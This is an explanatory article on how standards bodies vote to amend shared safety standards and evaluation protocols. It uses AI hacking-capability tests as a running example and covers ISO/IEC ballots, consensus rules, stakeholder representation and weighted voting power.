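# Industry voting rules for amending shared safety standards and evaluation protocols

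## What is an industry vote on a safety standard?

An industry vote on a safety standard is a formal ballot in which companies, often alongside other interested parties, approve or reject a change to shared safety requirements. Such votes settle the wording of rules for electrical equipment, power grids and web security. A standards body is the organisation that drafts, approves and publishes the rules. An amendment is any change to an existing text, whether it tightens, loosens or only clarifies it.

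A shared safety standard is a written set of safety requirements that several organisations follow, either voluntarily or because they are required to. An evaluation protocol is the agreed procedure for testing a system. It specifies what to test, how, with which data, and how to score and report the result. For bicycle helmets, the standard limits the shock that may reach the rider's head in a crash, and the protocol sets the height from which a laboratory drops the helmet, the surface it lands on and the number of samples. If the drop height increases, a helmet that used to pass may fail even though the limit hasn't changed, so a vote on a test procedure can matter as much as a vote on the requirement itself.

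AI developers could likewise agree not to release a model that can break into a defended computer network unaided. The protocol for that standard would specify the practice networks, the tools the model gets, the number of attempts, and the credit for partial success. In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Fort (2024) classifies such procedures as measurement and product-testing standards, a category in which Fort found that much work remained.

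Safety standards and evaluation protocols go out of date as products change and users discover flaws. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) describes a case involving the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which is a set of rules for exchanging data between AI agents and outside tools, not an evaluation protocol. In March 2025 its specification gained an optional method for controlling access to restricted servers. Many server developers lacked the expertise to implement the method correctly, and researchers who tested live servers found a related flaw in 96.6% of them. By November 2025, eight months later, the specification had moved to another method, keeping the old one as a fallback so that existing servers would still work. At the two main international standards bodies, Fort gives five years as the typical interval between revisions, though a committee there may start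 one at any time.

### The life of an amendment

Suppose an international evaluation protocol gives an AI model one attempt at each of a set of hacking tasks. A testing laboratory thinks this is too lenient and wants the protocol to require ten attempts at each task. A model with a 20% chance of succeeding on each attempt would usually fail if it had only one, but it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

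The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on AI, and ISO/IEC (2026) set out the steps such a proposal would take. In joint committees, each country has one vote, cast by its national standards body. Companies do not vote, but they influence the vote through their national body and by sending experts.

The laboratory first has to persuade its national body to bring the proposal. The committee then decides whether to open the protocol for amendment. If the change would widen the document's scope, two-thirds of the participating members (countries that have signed up for active work) who vote must agree. Only the clause on attempts is open for comment. The committee calls for experts, and a working group drafts the new wording.

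The draft goes to the committee's members for at least eight weeks of comment. Some developers object through their national bodies that ten attempts will make testing ten times as expensive. The working group responds by letting a laboratory stop at the first success, which gives the same verdict for less money whenever the model succeeds early. The committee has to respond to every comment, and its chair then judges whether the members have reached consensus.

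The main ballot comes next. It lasts 12 weeks and is open to all national bodies, including those outside the committee. To pass, an amendment needs at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members to be in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast to be against. Abstentions and no votes without technical reasons don't count. In an example ballot, 19 participating members vote yes, 7 vote no and 4 abstain. One of the seven no votes comes without technical reasons, so the result is 19 to 6, or 76% in favour. Six other countries vote, five for and one against, which makes 7 negative votes out of 31, or 23%, so the amendment passes. If those six countries had split evenly, the negative share would have been 29% and the amendment would have failed, even with the same votes from participating members.

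If the committee makes technical changes in response to ballot comments, the revised text usually goes to a final six-week ballot under the same two tests, and nobody may change its substance at that stage. If the committee makes no technical changes, the text goes straight to publication. A national body that objects to the outcome has eight weeks to appeal, first to the management board and then to the council board, whose decision is final. An appeal against a draft must concern a question of principle or a threat to the reputation of ISO or IEC, so losing the technical argument is not sufficient grounds. The eight-week comment period and the two ballots take 26 weeks in total, not counting time for drafting or debate.

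The rulebook of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI 2025, confirmed as still in force by ANSI 2026) gives anyone with a direct and material interest the right to comment on a draft standard. Only a smaller group, the consensus body, votes on it. Its members come from different interest groups, such as producers and users. An objector gets a written reply with reasons. If the objection stands, the standard's developer must show it to the consensus body, whose members may then change their votes.

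### The terms of a ballot

With the same member preferences, an amendment can pass or fail depending on a few settings in the voting rules. The examples below assume a standards body of 20 members with one vote each, unless otherwise stated.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quorum | The minimum participation without which a ballot does not count | With a quorum of 11, a ballot of 10 in favour and none against fails |
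| Approval threshold | The share of the counted vote that an amendment needs | At two-thirds, 15 counted votes must include 10 in favour |
| Abstention | A ballot that takes neither side | 10 yes, 4 no and 6 abstaining is 71% in favour if abstentions drop out, 50% if they stay in |
| Weighted voting | Some members' votes count for more than others' | One firm has 10 votes and ten firms have 1 each; the big firm and one ally win 11 to 9 |
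| Class voting | The body counts results by type of interest | Developers vote 12 to 0 for, users 5 to 3 against; 75% are in favour, but the change fails if each class must agree |
| Blocking minority | The smallest group that can stop an amendment by voting against it | With 20 votes cast and a two-thirds threshold, 7 |
| Override | The power of a board, regulator or other authority to adopt what the voters rejected, or refuse what they approved | Members reject a change 12 to 8, and the regulator imposes it |

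These settings interact, sometimes in ways their drafters may not have intended. ANSI offers a sample rule under which a majority of the consensus body must vote, counting abstentions, and two-thirds of those voting must approve, not counting abstentions. In a body of 30, the quorum is 16. If 10 of those 16 abstain, an amendment can pass by four votes to two, with the support of 13% of the members. Under the ISO/IEC rules, the two-thirds test is redundant when only participating members vote, because allowing at most one-quarter against already requires three-quarters in favour. The two-thirds test matters only when participating members support the change less than other voters do.

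### Consensus and counting

Standards bodies use "consensus" to mean something less than unanimity. ISO/IEC defines it as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. During drafting, the chair judges whether consensus exists. Sustained opponents have a right to be heard but no veto, and a two-thirds vote can settle the matter if the chair is in doubt. Once a formal ballot opens, the vote count decides the outcome and sustained opposition has no special standing. ANSI treats a vote as part of the evidence that consensus exists.

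The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains most of the internet's core protocols, tries to avoid votes. It has no formal membership, so nobody could draw up a list of voters. Its working groups look for "rough consensus", which Resnick (2014) explains in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* as meaning that the group must have addressed every objection but need not have accommodated every one. A chair may ask people to hum for or against an option to gauge opinion and see where to begin the discussion, but the hum is not supposed to decide the outcome.

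Two of Resnick's cases show how far this is from a ballot. In one, a hundred participants support a new protocol, and a few warn that it will congest the network because it has no way to back off. Nobody answers the warning, so there is no consensus despite the large majority. In the other, a handful of experts choose a well-tested algorithm after answering a colleague who prefers a more elegant one. The colleague then recruits a hundred people, most of them from the same company, to post in support of the elegant one. The chair asks each of them for new information, and nobody replies. The chair may then declare rough consensus for the original choice, even though five people support it and a hundred oppose it.

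A simple majority vote would have gone the other way both times. Rough consensus makes it useless to fill the room with supporters, at least where the chair is competent and stubborn. But much then depends on the chair's judgement. Resnick admits that the second case is probably the hardest call a chair could face, and that an appeals body would struggle to resolve it. His paper is also a statement of principles, which he wrote partly because he saw working groups going back to counting heads. Influence can also be uneven without votes. Bucknall and colleagues cite an analysis in which the most influential tenth of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of the IETF's draft documents from 2010 to 2019.

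### Voting on the text, choosing a board, or only commenting

"Members have a say" can mean three different things. Members may vote on the text of each amendment, as national bodies do at ISO and IEC. They may choose a board that decides, in which case a member who dislikes an amendment can lobby the directors or try to replace them later, but cannot vote the amendment down. Or they may only comment, while someone else decides.

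MCP shows how easily these can be confused. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body with paid tiers of membership, has hosted MCP since December 2025. According to Bucknall and colleagues, each of the eight platinum members appoints one person to the governing board, the gold members share a single seat, and silver members have none. The board handles the budget and admits new projects, but it does not decide MCP's technical content. Anyone may propose a technical change, and a small group of maintainers decides whether to accept it, with ultimate authority held by two lead maintainers. So a silver member has neither a seat on the board nor a vote on the protocol's text. Three platinum members, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI, can each veto changes to the foundation's charter during its first three years.

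Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan to model a Standards Authority for Frontier AI on FINRA, the US financial self-regulator (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Press reports had not given its voting rules by late September 2026, so it is not yet clear which arrangement will govern it.

### Voluntary, contractual and legal force

Most standards are voluntary when a standards body publishes them. They become binding when a customer or trade network writes them into its contracts, or when lawmakers refer to them in regulation. For example, the IETF standardised the encrypted web protocol HTTPS in 2000, but most websites were free to ignore it. Bucknall and colleagues report that half of the most popular sites still used the unencrypted version by default in 2017. However, the payment card industry required encryption on sites that took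 card payments, and the US government then told all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016.

Losing a vote has more serious consequences as the standard becomes more binding. If the standard is voluntary, a company that loses can carry on as before and give up the right to claim compliance. If the standard is a condition of its contracts, the company may lose its customers by ignoring the amendment. If the law refers to the standard, any company that ignores the amendment faces penalties, even if it never joined the standards body. The voters are then in effect helping to write law, as power companies do when they vote on reliability rules for the North American grid, and the case for letting a public authority override the vote is much stronger.

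Companies can also have less freedom than the word "voluntary" suggests. A company unhappy with MCP may legally copy the project and develop its own version. Bucknall and colleagues think this is probably infeasible because many of the companies that might back a rival already support MCP through the foundation. A company without a workable alternative has to accept amendments it had no vote on, even though no law or contract binds it to them.

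## Why let the affected parties decide, and who counts as affected?

A standards body could leave its amendments to a panel of engineers or to a regulator. Supporters of a vote by the affected parties make three claims: together these parties know more than an appointed panel, they will obey a rule they have approved, and they have a right to a say. The first claim is a reason to include voters who understand the question, the second to include the companies that have to carry out the rule, and the third to include everyone the rule protects or burdens.

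### Pooling knowledge

The mathematical basis for the first claim is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem assumes that a yes-or-no question has a correct answer, that each voter has the same probability of being right, and that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If that probability is above one half, the majority in a group of three or more (an odd number, to avoid ties) is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. If the probability is below one half, the majority does worse than a single voter, and larger groups do worse still.

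Five laboratories might vote on whether ten attempts at a hacking task measure an AI model's ability better than one attempt does. If each laboratory is right 70% of the time, the chance that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3², or 30.9%, because there are ten ways to choose the three. The chance is 36.0% for exactly four and 16.8% for all five, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. If each laboratory is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 32% of the time. With fifteen laboratories, the two figures move further apart, to 95% and 21%.

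Many votes on amendments have no correct answer. Whether ten attempts catch more of the dangerous models is a question of fact, but whether the extra detection justifies the extra computing bill depends on how much a voter cares about each. Two members can disagree about that without either being mistaken. Defenders of voting can reply that evaluation protocols raise many factual questions, such as whether a test gives the same result when repeated, or whether a model can pass it by recalling published answers. A body could also settle those questions first and argue about cost afterwards.

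The theorem also covers only two options. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) give an example with 23 voters and three options in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, a position paper on combining conflicting human judgements when training AI models. If the options are one, five or ten attempts, the voters prefer one attempt to five by 12 to 11, five to ten by 13 to 10, and ten to one by 15 to 8. Every option loses to another, and three well-known counting methods pick three different winners. Standards bodies can avoid this by holding a vote between a single fixed text and the status quo, but that gives a good deal of power to whoever drafts it.

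Independence is the premise that industry votes fit least well. Suppose three of the five laboratories have no results of their own and rely on the same consultant's report. They always vote together and form the majority, so the other two votes never change the result, and the group is right only when the consultant is, which is 70% of the time. Sharing information can still be worth the loss of independence. If a comment period raises everyone's accuracy to 85% but leaves them all with the same opinion, the group is right 85% of the time, slightly more often than a majority of five independent voters who are each right 70% of the time.

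Shared incentives do more damage because they push the errors in one direction. For example, five developers may all find it easier to believe that a costly test is unnecessary. If each judges correctly 90% of the time when the test is unnecessary but only 40% of the time when it is needed, the majority is right 99% of the time in the first case and 32% in the second. If the two cases are equally common, the group is right about 65% of the time overall, the same as a single developer, and nearly all its mistakes are rejections of tests that the industry needed.

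The best reply is to change the voters. Suppose two of the developers are replaced by customers with the opposite bias (90% accurate when the test is needed, 40% when it isn't) and a third by a neutral laboratory that is right 70% of the time. The individual voters are hardly more accurate on average, but the majority is right about 81% of the time whether or not the test is needed. The jury theorem therefore gives an industry body more reason to seek a mixed electorate than a large one, though it is often cited in support of large ones.

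Some evidence that affected parties pool what they know comes from negotiated rulemaking, a US procedure in which a government agency seats the affected groups on a committee and asks them to agree on a draft rule. *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (Freeman and Langbein, 2000) reports interviews with more than 100 participants in eight such negotiations at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Participants named each other as a source of learning nearly four times as often as they named the agency. But some held information back. Of the reasons participants gave for missing facts, 31% were that somebody had the facts and did not share them. Environmental groups were also at a disadvantage. None of their representatives reported having all the information they needed, compared with 70% of the answers from business.

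### Consent and lawsuits

Negotiated rulemaking is also a good test of the second claim, that parties who have agreed to a rule will obey it and will not fight it in court. The committee works by consensus, which the governing statute defines as unanimity unless the members unanimously agree to a lower threshold. The agency then usually publishes the agreed text as its proposal, takes public comments and issues a final rule. Members of a committee that reaches consensus have consented more fully than the voters in an ordinary ballot, where a sizeable minority may have voted no, so if consent prevents disputes, it should do so here.

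Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, checked this against court records. He identified every negotiated rulemaking that a federal agency had announced by the end of 1996. There were 67, of which 35 had produced a final rule, 12 of them at the EPA. Supporters of the procedure had long said that 80% of ordinary EPA rules ended up in court. Coglianese traced that figure to speeches by a former head of the agency and found no analysis behind it. His own counts were much lower:

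| EPA rules | Number of rules | Court challenges | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated rules, to 1996 | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| All rules, 1987–1991 | 1,568 | 411 | 26% |
| Significant rules under two major statutes, 1980–1991 | 220 | 77 | 35% |

Negotiation also saved little time. The 12 negotiated rules took 2.8 years on average, versus 3.0 years for a comparison group of EPA rules. The gap disappears if three unfinished negotiations are counted as ending in December 1996.

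Coglianese argues that the rules the agency chose to negotiate were, if anything, probably less contentious than others, because official guidance recommended negotiation for rules with few affected parties and no clash of fundamental values. The sample is small, however. If negotiated rules were challenged in court at the same 35% rate as other significant rules, six or more of the twelve would be challenged by chance about one time in five, so the figures don't show that negotiation provokes lawsuits. They are still strong evidence against a large benefit, because if negotiation had halved the rate, there would be six or more challenges only about one time in a hundred.

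The individual cases help explain why consent did so little to prevent legal challenges. In the negotiation over coatings for wood furniture, the furniture makers, their coating suppliers and environmental groups agreed to list certain other chemicals as "of potential concern". Three chemical trade associations without seats on the committee sued over the list. An association of tank-truck companies, also without a seat, challenged a cleaner-petrol rule that made its members liable for the fuel they carried. An asbestos industry group that did take part signed the committee's statement on asbestos in schools, but still challenged the final rule. Coglianese concludes that negotiation creates its own disputes over who gets a seat and what the agreement meant, and that a company feels more aggrieved when an agency departs from a deal than when it ignores a comment.

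Philip Harter, who did more than anyone to develop the procedure, rejected these findings. According to Freeman and Langbein's summary, he argued that Coglianese had used the wrong start and end dates and counted an abandoned negotiation as complete, and that the corrected figures showed a time saving of about 32%. Harter also pointed out that none of the challenged rules matched what the committee had agreed. Coglianese had already noted that outsiders sued over provisions the participants found acceptable, as in the furniture case. He later replied in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* (2001) that the procedure's promises remained unfulfilled.

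Even if Harter is right about the departures from the agreed text, his argument is of limited use to a standards body. Members consent to particular wording, and a later change can undo their consent, which is a good reason for the ISO/IEC rule against changing the substance of a text at its final ballot. But his argument doesn't help companies that took no part in agreeing on the text.

Freeman and Langbein report that participants gave negotiated rulemaking an average rating of 2.1 on a scale from −5 to +5, and that 79% of the ratings were positive. In a second round of interviews, participants in negotiated rulemaking were more satisfied than those in conventional rulemaking, even after allowing for how much they thought their organisation had gained. Freeman and Langbein call this a legitimacy benefit. They consider it more important than speed, and think that time and lawsuits are the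 wrong measures of negotiated rulemaking.

This benefit is real but limited. Freeman and Langbein define legitimacy as acceptability to those who helped develop the rule, which leaves out the tank-truck companies. Coglianese notes that only six of the 101 people in the first round came from the one negotiation that failed. In a preliminary draft of the second round, 85% of participants in negotiated rules and 76% in conventional ones said the benefits of taking part at least equalled the costs, but the difference was not statistically significant. Satisfaction also doesn't show that companies followed the rules, which neither the interviews nor the court records measure.

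### Consent and compliance

The chemical industry provides more direct evidence on compliance. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990, after this and several other well-publicised accidents, 14% of Americans had a favourable view of the industry, down from 30% a decade earlier. In October 1989 the members of its main US trade association ratified Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that every member had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no emission levels. Each company chose its own targets and reported on its own progress, and the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

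*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme's members had cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. It used the toxic emissions reports that US factories must file with the EPA, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and calculated the pollution expected from a facility based on its size and branch of the industry. They scored each firm by how far its facilities' pollution differed, on average, from that expectation. The sample included 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

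Members started out dirtier than comparable firms and then improved more slowly. From 1990, their scores improved by 0.045 points a year less than non-members' scores, on a scale where the standard deviation between firms was 0.8. The pattern was similar for total emissions. After 1990, the yearly rate at which non-members cut emissions rose by about 11 percentage points from its 1987–1989 level, while members' rate hardly changed.

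The finding that members did worse is fragile. It loses statistical significance when King and Lenox compare each firm only with itself over time, though few firms joined or left, which gave this method little data. The finding that members did no better held in every version of the analysis. The study measured only toxic emissions, so members may have improved in other areas, such as emergency planning. It also cannot isolate the effect of voting, because nobody had imposed the same codes on a comparison group without its consent. Still, these companies had approved a programme meant to improve their environmental performance, and on the main public measure of that performance they did no better than companies that had not approved it.

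King and Lenox put this down to the lack of penalties. A polluting company could join, benefit from the programme's reputation and carry on much as before. They contrast the programme with the nuclear power industry's safety institute, which was backed by a government regulator that could order a plant to shut down. Responsible Care later changed in the direction they had recommended. According to the industry's response in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a new management system had replaced the old codes, and the programme had added mandatory security requirements with third-party verification.

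In a later article, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business), King lists what effective programmes have in common: outside pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, impartial checks on compliance, and a forum where members can discuss and create new rules. On this account, voting is useful because programmes need a way to adjust, but it cannot replace inspection. An AI developer that votes for a ten-attempt hacking test still has an incentive to run it carelessly if nobody checks the results.

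### The right to a say

The third claim is that people have a right to a say in decisions that affect their interests, whether or not their say improves the outcome. Philosophers call this the all-affected principle. Robert Goodin examined it in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) and found it far more demanding than it sounds. Whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who votes. If a standards body adopts the ten-attempt test, developers pay more; if it rejects the test, an undetected hacking model may harm other people instead. The list of voters has to be drawn up before anyone knows which will happen. Goodin's answer is to include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which comes close to giving everybody a vote on everything.

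Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey offer a less sweeping version of the principle in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010). They argue that a person's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. People with a tiny stake then get very little power, so it matters much less exactly where the cutoff for voting is set.

Suppose a new safety test would reduce the welfare of three developers by 10 units each and raise that of 100 users by 0.5 units each, for a total harm of 30 and a total benefit of 50. If only the developers vote, they reject it three to none, but if everyone votes in proportion to their stake, it passes 50 to 30. If the benefit were only 0.1 units per user, or 10 in total, the test would do three times as much harm as good. It would still pass 100 to 3 if everyone had one vote, but it would fail 30 to 10 if votes were in proportion to stakes. Voting in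 proportion to stakes always picks the option with the larger total benefit if everyone votes for their own interest and the stakes are measured correctly.

The main difficulty is measuring the stakes. A developer can document the cost of a test with invoices, but a user's stake is a small change in the probability of a harm that may never have happened before. The experts who could estimate that change often work for the developers. If a larger stake brings more votes, parties also have a reason to overstate theirs. In practice, standards bodies use rough substitutes such as sales volume or membership fees, which reflect how much business a member does but are poor measures of how much danger anyone is in.

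### Who has a stake in an AI safety standard?

Under the earlier proposal to give AI models ten attempts at each hacking task instead of one, the large developers would pay for the extra testing and might have to delay a release. They would also benefit if the testing helped prevent a rival's disaster, which could bring lawsuits or strict laws for the whole industry.

A $2 million test costs 0.004% of annual revenue for a developer with $50 billion in sales, and 10% for one with $20 million. A large developer might therefore support an expensive standard because it keeps competitors out, so its vote in favour is weak evidence that the standard is good. A small developer's vote against may reflect its finances more than the merits of the test.

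Deployers, the companies that build someone else's model into their own products, are also affected. A bank that uses a model to answer customers wants new versions quickly, but it also relies on the test results because it can't easily repeat the tests itself. The bank's customers are the users, who know little about the protocol and may not even know which model they are talking to.

Bystanders have no dealings with the model. If a criminal uses it to break into a hospital's network, the hospital and its patients suffer, although none of them bought the model or agreed to its terms. Individual bystanders may well have the most at stake. A standards body leaves them out if it recruits its voters from the AI industry and its customers, or if it gives votes only to the companies that the standard binds.

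Conitzer and colleagues face a similar problem in deciding whose judgements should shape an AI model's behaviour. They start with everyone the system will affect, including small children and animals, who would need somebody else to speak for them. Since nobody can consult them all, they suggest choosing a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or letting people elect or appoint delegates. A standards body could fill a few seats in the same ways, though the new members would need time and technical help to follow a debate about test design.

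### Those who pay and those who bear the risk

The companies that pay for compliance usually hold the votes on a safety standard, while most of the people who bear the risk do not. This is partly because the costs fall on a few organisations and the benefits are spread thinly. For example, an extra test might cost five developers $1 million each and reduce by one in a thousand the chance of an attack that would cost ten million people $1,000 each. The expected benefit is $10 million, twice the cost, but only $1 per person. A developer could sensibly spend hundreds of thousands of dollars fighting the test, but nobody who would benefit has reason to spend more than a dollar supporting it, or even to find out about the ballot.

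Industry representatives can answer that developers will vote with public safety in mind because they also lose when their products hurt people, through lawsuits, lost customers and damage to the industry's reputation. This argument works best where the voters themselves suffer the damage. King and Lenox compare chemical companies with fishermen, who lose their own catch if they overfish. The chemical companies were protecting their shared reputation, which pollution damages only if the public finds out and blames them. A trade association in that position can try to change public opinion as well as reduce pollution. Similarly, AI developers lose from the hospital attack if people trace it to a model and blame its developer. Rules that make developers report incidents or pay for harm would bring their interests closer to the public's, whoever has the vote.

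Public-interest groups can take seats on behalf of the people at risk, as they did on EPA committees. Freeman and Langbein report that 42% of environmental respondents found the decision to take part difficult, against 23% of business respondents, and that smaller groups more often lacked money and expertise. Even among participants, only 65% thought the committees had included every interest that belonged there. They found no sign, however, that the poorer groups' disadvantages gave business undue influence over the final rules. But the EPA took part in the negotiations and still wrote the final rule itself. An industry body without a public authority in that role would give weaker groups less protection.

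Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, raises this objection to the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which the AI companies will fund. The authority is modelled on FINRA, which answers to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, but no comparable regulator oversees the AI version. Austin also cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. This suggests that people outside the industry would accept more delay than the industry's present incentives favour. But a standards body can't use the poll to decide how many attempts a hacking test should allow, and few of the people polled would claim to know.

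Goodin doubts that a vote for all affected people would be workable, and considers substitutes. One is to limit what insiders may decide without the outsiders' agreement; another is to make insiders compensate the people they harm. For a safety standard, the first could mean letting a regulator override a vote that weakens the rules. The second could mean making developers liable. If a model passed the hacking test and was then used to attack a hospital that had no vote on the test, the hospital could at least recover its losses from the developer.

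## How do weights and classes of voters change the outcome?

In 1964 the governing board of Nassau County, New York, had six members with 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes. A motion needed 58 of the 115 votes to pass. Any two of the three largest members could pass a motion, and nothing could pass without two of them, so the other three never affected a result, even though one of them held 18% of the votes. The lawyer John Banzhaf used this case in a 1965 article to argue that extra votes do not reliably bring extra influence.

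### Shares of votes and shares of power

The Banzhaf index counts how often a member's vote decides the result. A member is decisive in a given combination of the other members' yes and no votes if the amendment passes when the member votes yes and fails when the member votes no. With n members, there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ such combinations. Dividing the number in which a member is decisive by 2ⁿ⁻¹ gives the member's chance of being decisive if all the others vote by tossing a coin. Dividing it by the sum of all members' counts gives the member's share of the power.

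Suppose six AI developers divide 100 votes in proportion to revenue. Company A has 40, B has 25, C has 15, D has 10, and E and F have 5 each. If an amendment needs 67 votes, A has a veto, because the other five hold only 60. With A in favour, the amendment needs 27 more. B and at least one other company can supply them, which happens in 15 of the 32 combinations of the other five companies' votes. If B votes no, then C, D and at least one of E and F must all vote yes, which happens in three more. A is decisive in these 18 combinations. The same method gives 12 for B, 4 each for C and D, and 2 each for E and F. The counts total 42, so A has 18/42, or 43%, of the voting power.

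| Company | Votes | Banzhaf share, 67 needed | Banzhaf share, 51 needed | Shapley–Shubik share, 67 needed | Shapley–Shubik share, 51 needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 43% | 48% | 53% | 48% |
| B | 25 | 29% | 16% | 23% | 17% |
| C | 15 | 10% | 16% | 8% | 17% |
| D | 10 | 10% | 12% | 8% | 12% |
| E | 5 | 5% | 4% | 3% | 3% |
| F | 5 | 5% | 4% | 3% | 3% |

If the body lowers the threshold to 51 votes, A loses its veto but gains power. The sociologist James Coleman's 1971 suggestion to measure the power to stop things separately from the power to get things done helps explain why. At 67 votes, 18 of the 64 possible ballots pass, and A could defeat any of them by switching sides. At 51 votes, 30 pass and A could defeat 24. But A could rescue 71% of the failing ballots at 51 votes, compared with only 39% at 67. A company that can block changes can keep a weak safety standard in place,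 while one that can easily get changes through can also weaken a strong standard.

Lowering the threshold from 67 votes to 51 weakens B. A usually needs B to reach 67, but it can reach 51 with either B or C, so B's 25 votes then carry no more influence than C's 15.

With one vote per company, a two-thirds rule and a simple majority both require four votes out of six. Each company is then decisive when exactly three of the other five vote yes, which happens in 10 of 32 combinations, or 31%. E and F would gain a lot, since they are decisive only 6% of the time under the revenue weights. B would also gain by exchanging its 25 votes for one equal vote, since it is decisive 25% of the time under the revenue weights when the threshold is 51.

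Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik had proposed a different index in 1954. In their method, the six companies join the supporters of an amendment one at a time, in random order. The company whose votes bring the total up to the threshold is pivotal, and a company's index is the share of the 720 possible orders in which it is pivotal. The two indices nearly agree at a threshold of 51 votes, but at 67 Shapley and Shubik's gives A 53% and Banzhaf's gives it 43%. They differ because only a company with a veto can change the result when the other five are already in favour, which happens one time in six under Shapley and Shubik's method but one time in 32 with coin tosses. Their index therefore suits amendments on which companies tend to lean the same way, and Banzhaf's suits those that companies judge independently.

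Both indices are calculated from the voting rules alone, so they ignore the subject of the vote and any rivalries or alliances between companies. If B opposed everything that A supported, no amendment that B wanted could reach 67 votes, despite B's 29% share of the power. The indices are most useful for checking a proposed set of weights for surprises such as Nassau County's, and they are poor at predicting the result of any particular ballot.

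### What different weights reward

Members most often get extra votes for their size or financial contribution. This keeps large companies from leaving a body in which many small ones could outvote them, and it gives more say to those that pay most of the costs. It also rewards wealth itself. A Swedish system of 1866 gave especially rich voters as many as 5,000 votes each, according to *Weighted Voting Via No-Regret Learning* (Haghtalab, Noothigattu and Procaccia, 2017). Under its *Extracts from Statutes and Rules of Procedure* (2024), the International Science Council, a federation of scientific organisations, weights votes on financial matters by a member's place on the annual membership scale and uses a different system for everything else. A standards body could likewise link votes on its budget to fees, but not votes on the text of a safety test.

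A body whose members represent other people can weight each member's vote by the number of people represented. The British scientist Lionel Penrose argued in 1946 that weights in direct proportion to population favour large groups too much. Suppose each delegate votes as the majority of their group wishes. In a group of a million people who decide independently, one person's vote settles the group's position about once in 1,250 times. In a group 100 times larger, it does so about once in 12,500 times, which is only ten times less often. So to give everyone the same influence on the final result, a delegate's power should rise with the square root of the population. India has about 1,000 times as many people as Estonia, so it would have about 32 times the power. The two countries have one vote each at ISO and IEC, while Europe's standards bodies take population into account.

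Penrose's rule concerns power, so a body that allocates votes by square root may not give its members the power the rule prescribes, as the example of the six companies shows. The rule also depends heavily on people deciding independently. In 2004, Andrew Gelman, Jonathan Katz and Joseph Bafumi compared this assumption with election results and found that large electorates split far less evenly than coin tosses would. In that case, the square-root rule gives large groups too little power.

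In a 2006 article on voting weights for nations, Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson instead looked for the weights that produce the greatest total benefit. They found that a delegate's weight should reflect how much the delegate's group as a whole can expect to gain when the delegate gets their way. If people hold independent opinions, the larger side typically outnumbers the smaller by about 80 in a group of 10,000 and by about 800 in a group of a million. A group 100 times as large therefore has an expected net gain only ten times as large, so the weight should again grow with the square root of the population. But if opinions come in a few large blocs that grow with the population, the margin grows in proportion to the population, and so should the weight.

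This second case looks closer to the truth for many AI risks. An AI-assisted attack on a hospital network would harm its patients together, so their interests in the hacking test largely coincide. A delegate for a million such patients should therefore have about 100 times the weight of a delegate for 10,000. This assumes that the delegate follows the patients' interests, and an industry association that can count its members' customers does not necessarily represent them.

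### Weighting by competence

The jury theorem treats all voters as equally accurate. If they aren't, the most accurate rule gives more weight to voters who are right more often. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed in 1982 that a voter who is right with probability p should have a weight of ln(p/(1−p)), the logarithm of the odds that the voter is right.

The formula follows from how independent evidence combines. Support from a laboratory that is right 90% of the time raises the odds that an answer is correct by a factor of 9, while support from one that is right 60% of the time raises them by a factor of 1.5. Independent factors multiply, so three of the weaker laboratories together raise the odds by 1.5³, or about 3.4, which is still less than the better laboratory does alone. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so a body can add up weighted votes. The weights are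 2.2 for the better laboratory, 0.4 for each weaker one, and zero for a voter who is right half the time.

Leonardos, Reijsbergen and Piliouras (2019), in *Weighted Voting on the Blockchain*, apply these weights to computers that vote on whether to accept new entries in a shared digital ledger. Their example has two voters who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. With the log-odds weights, the two better voters decide whenever they agree, and the other three matter only when they don't. The group then approves a valid entry 93% of the time. Leonardos and colleagues set this against 56% for equal votes, but that figure assumes a two-thirds threshold while the 93% assumes a simple majority. A fairer comparison keeps the threshold fixed:

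| Threshold | Equal votes | Log-odds weights |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 88% | 93% |
| Two-thirds | 56% | 81% |

Under a simple majority, weighted voting improves the group's result modestly, raising it above the 90% that either of the better voters would achieve alone. Equal voting leaves it slightly below 90%.

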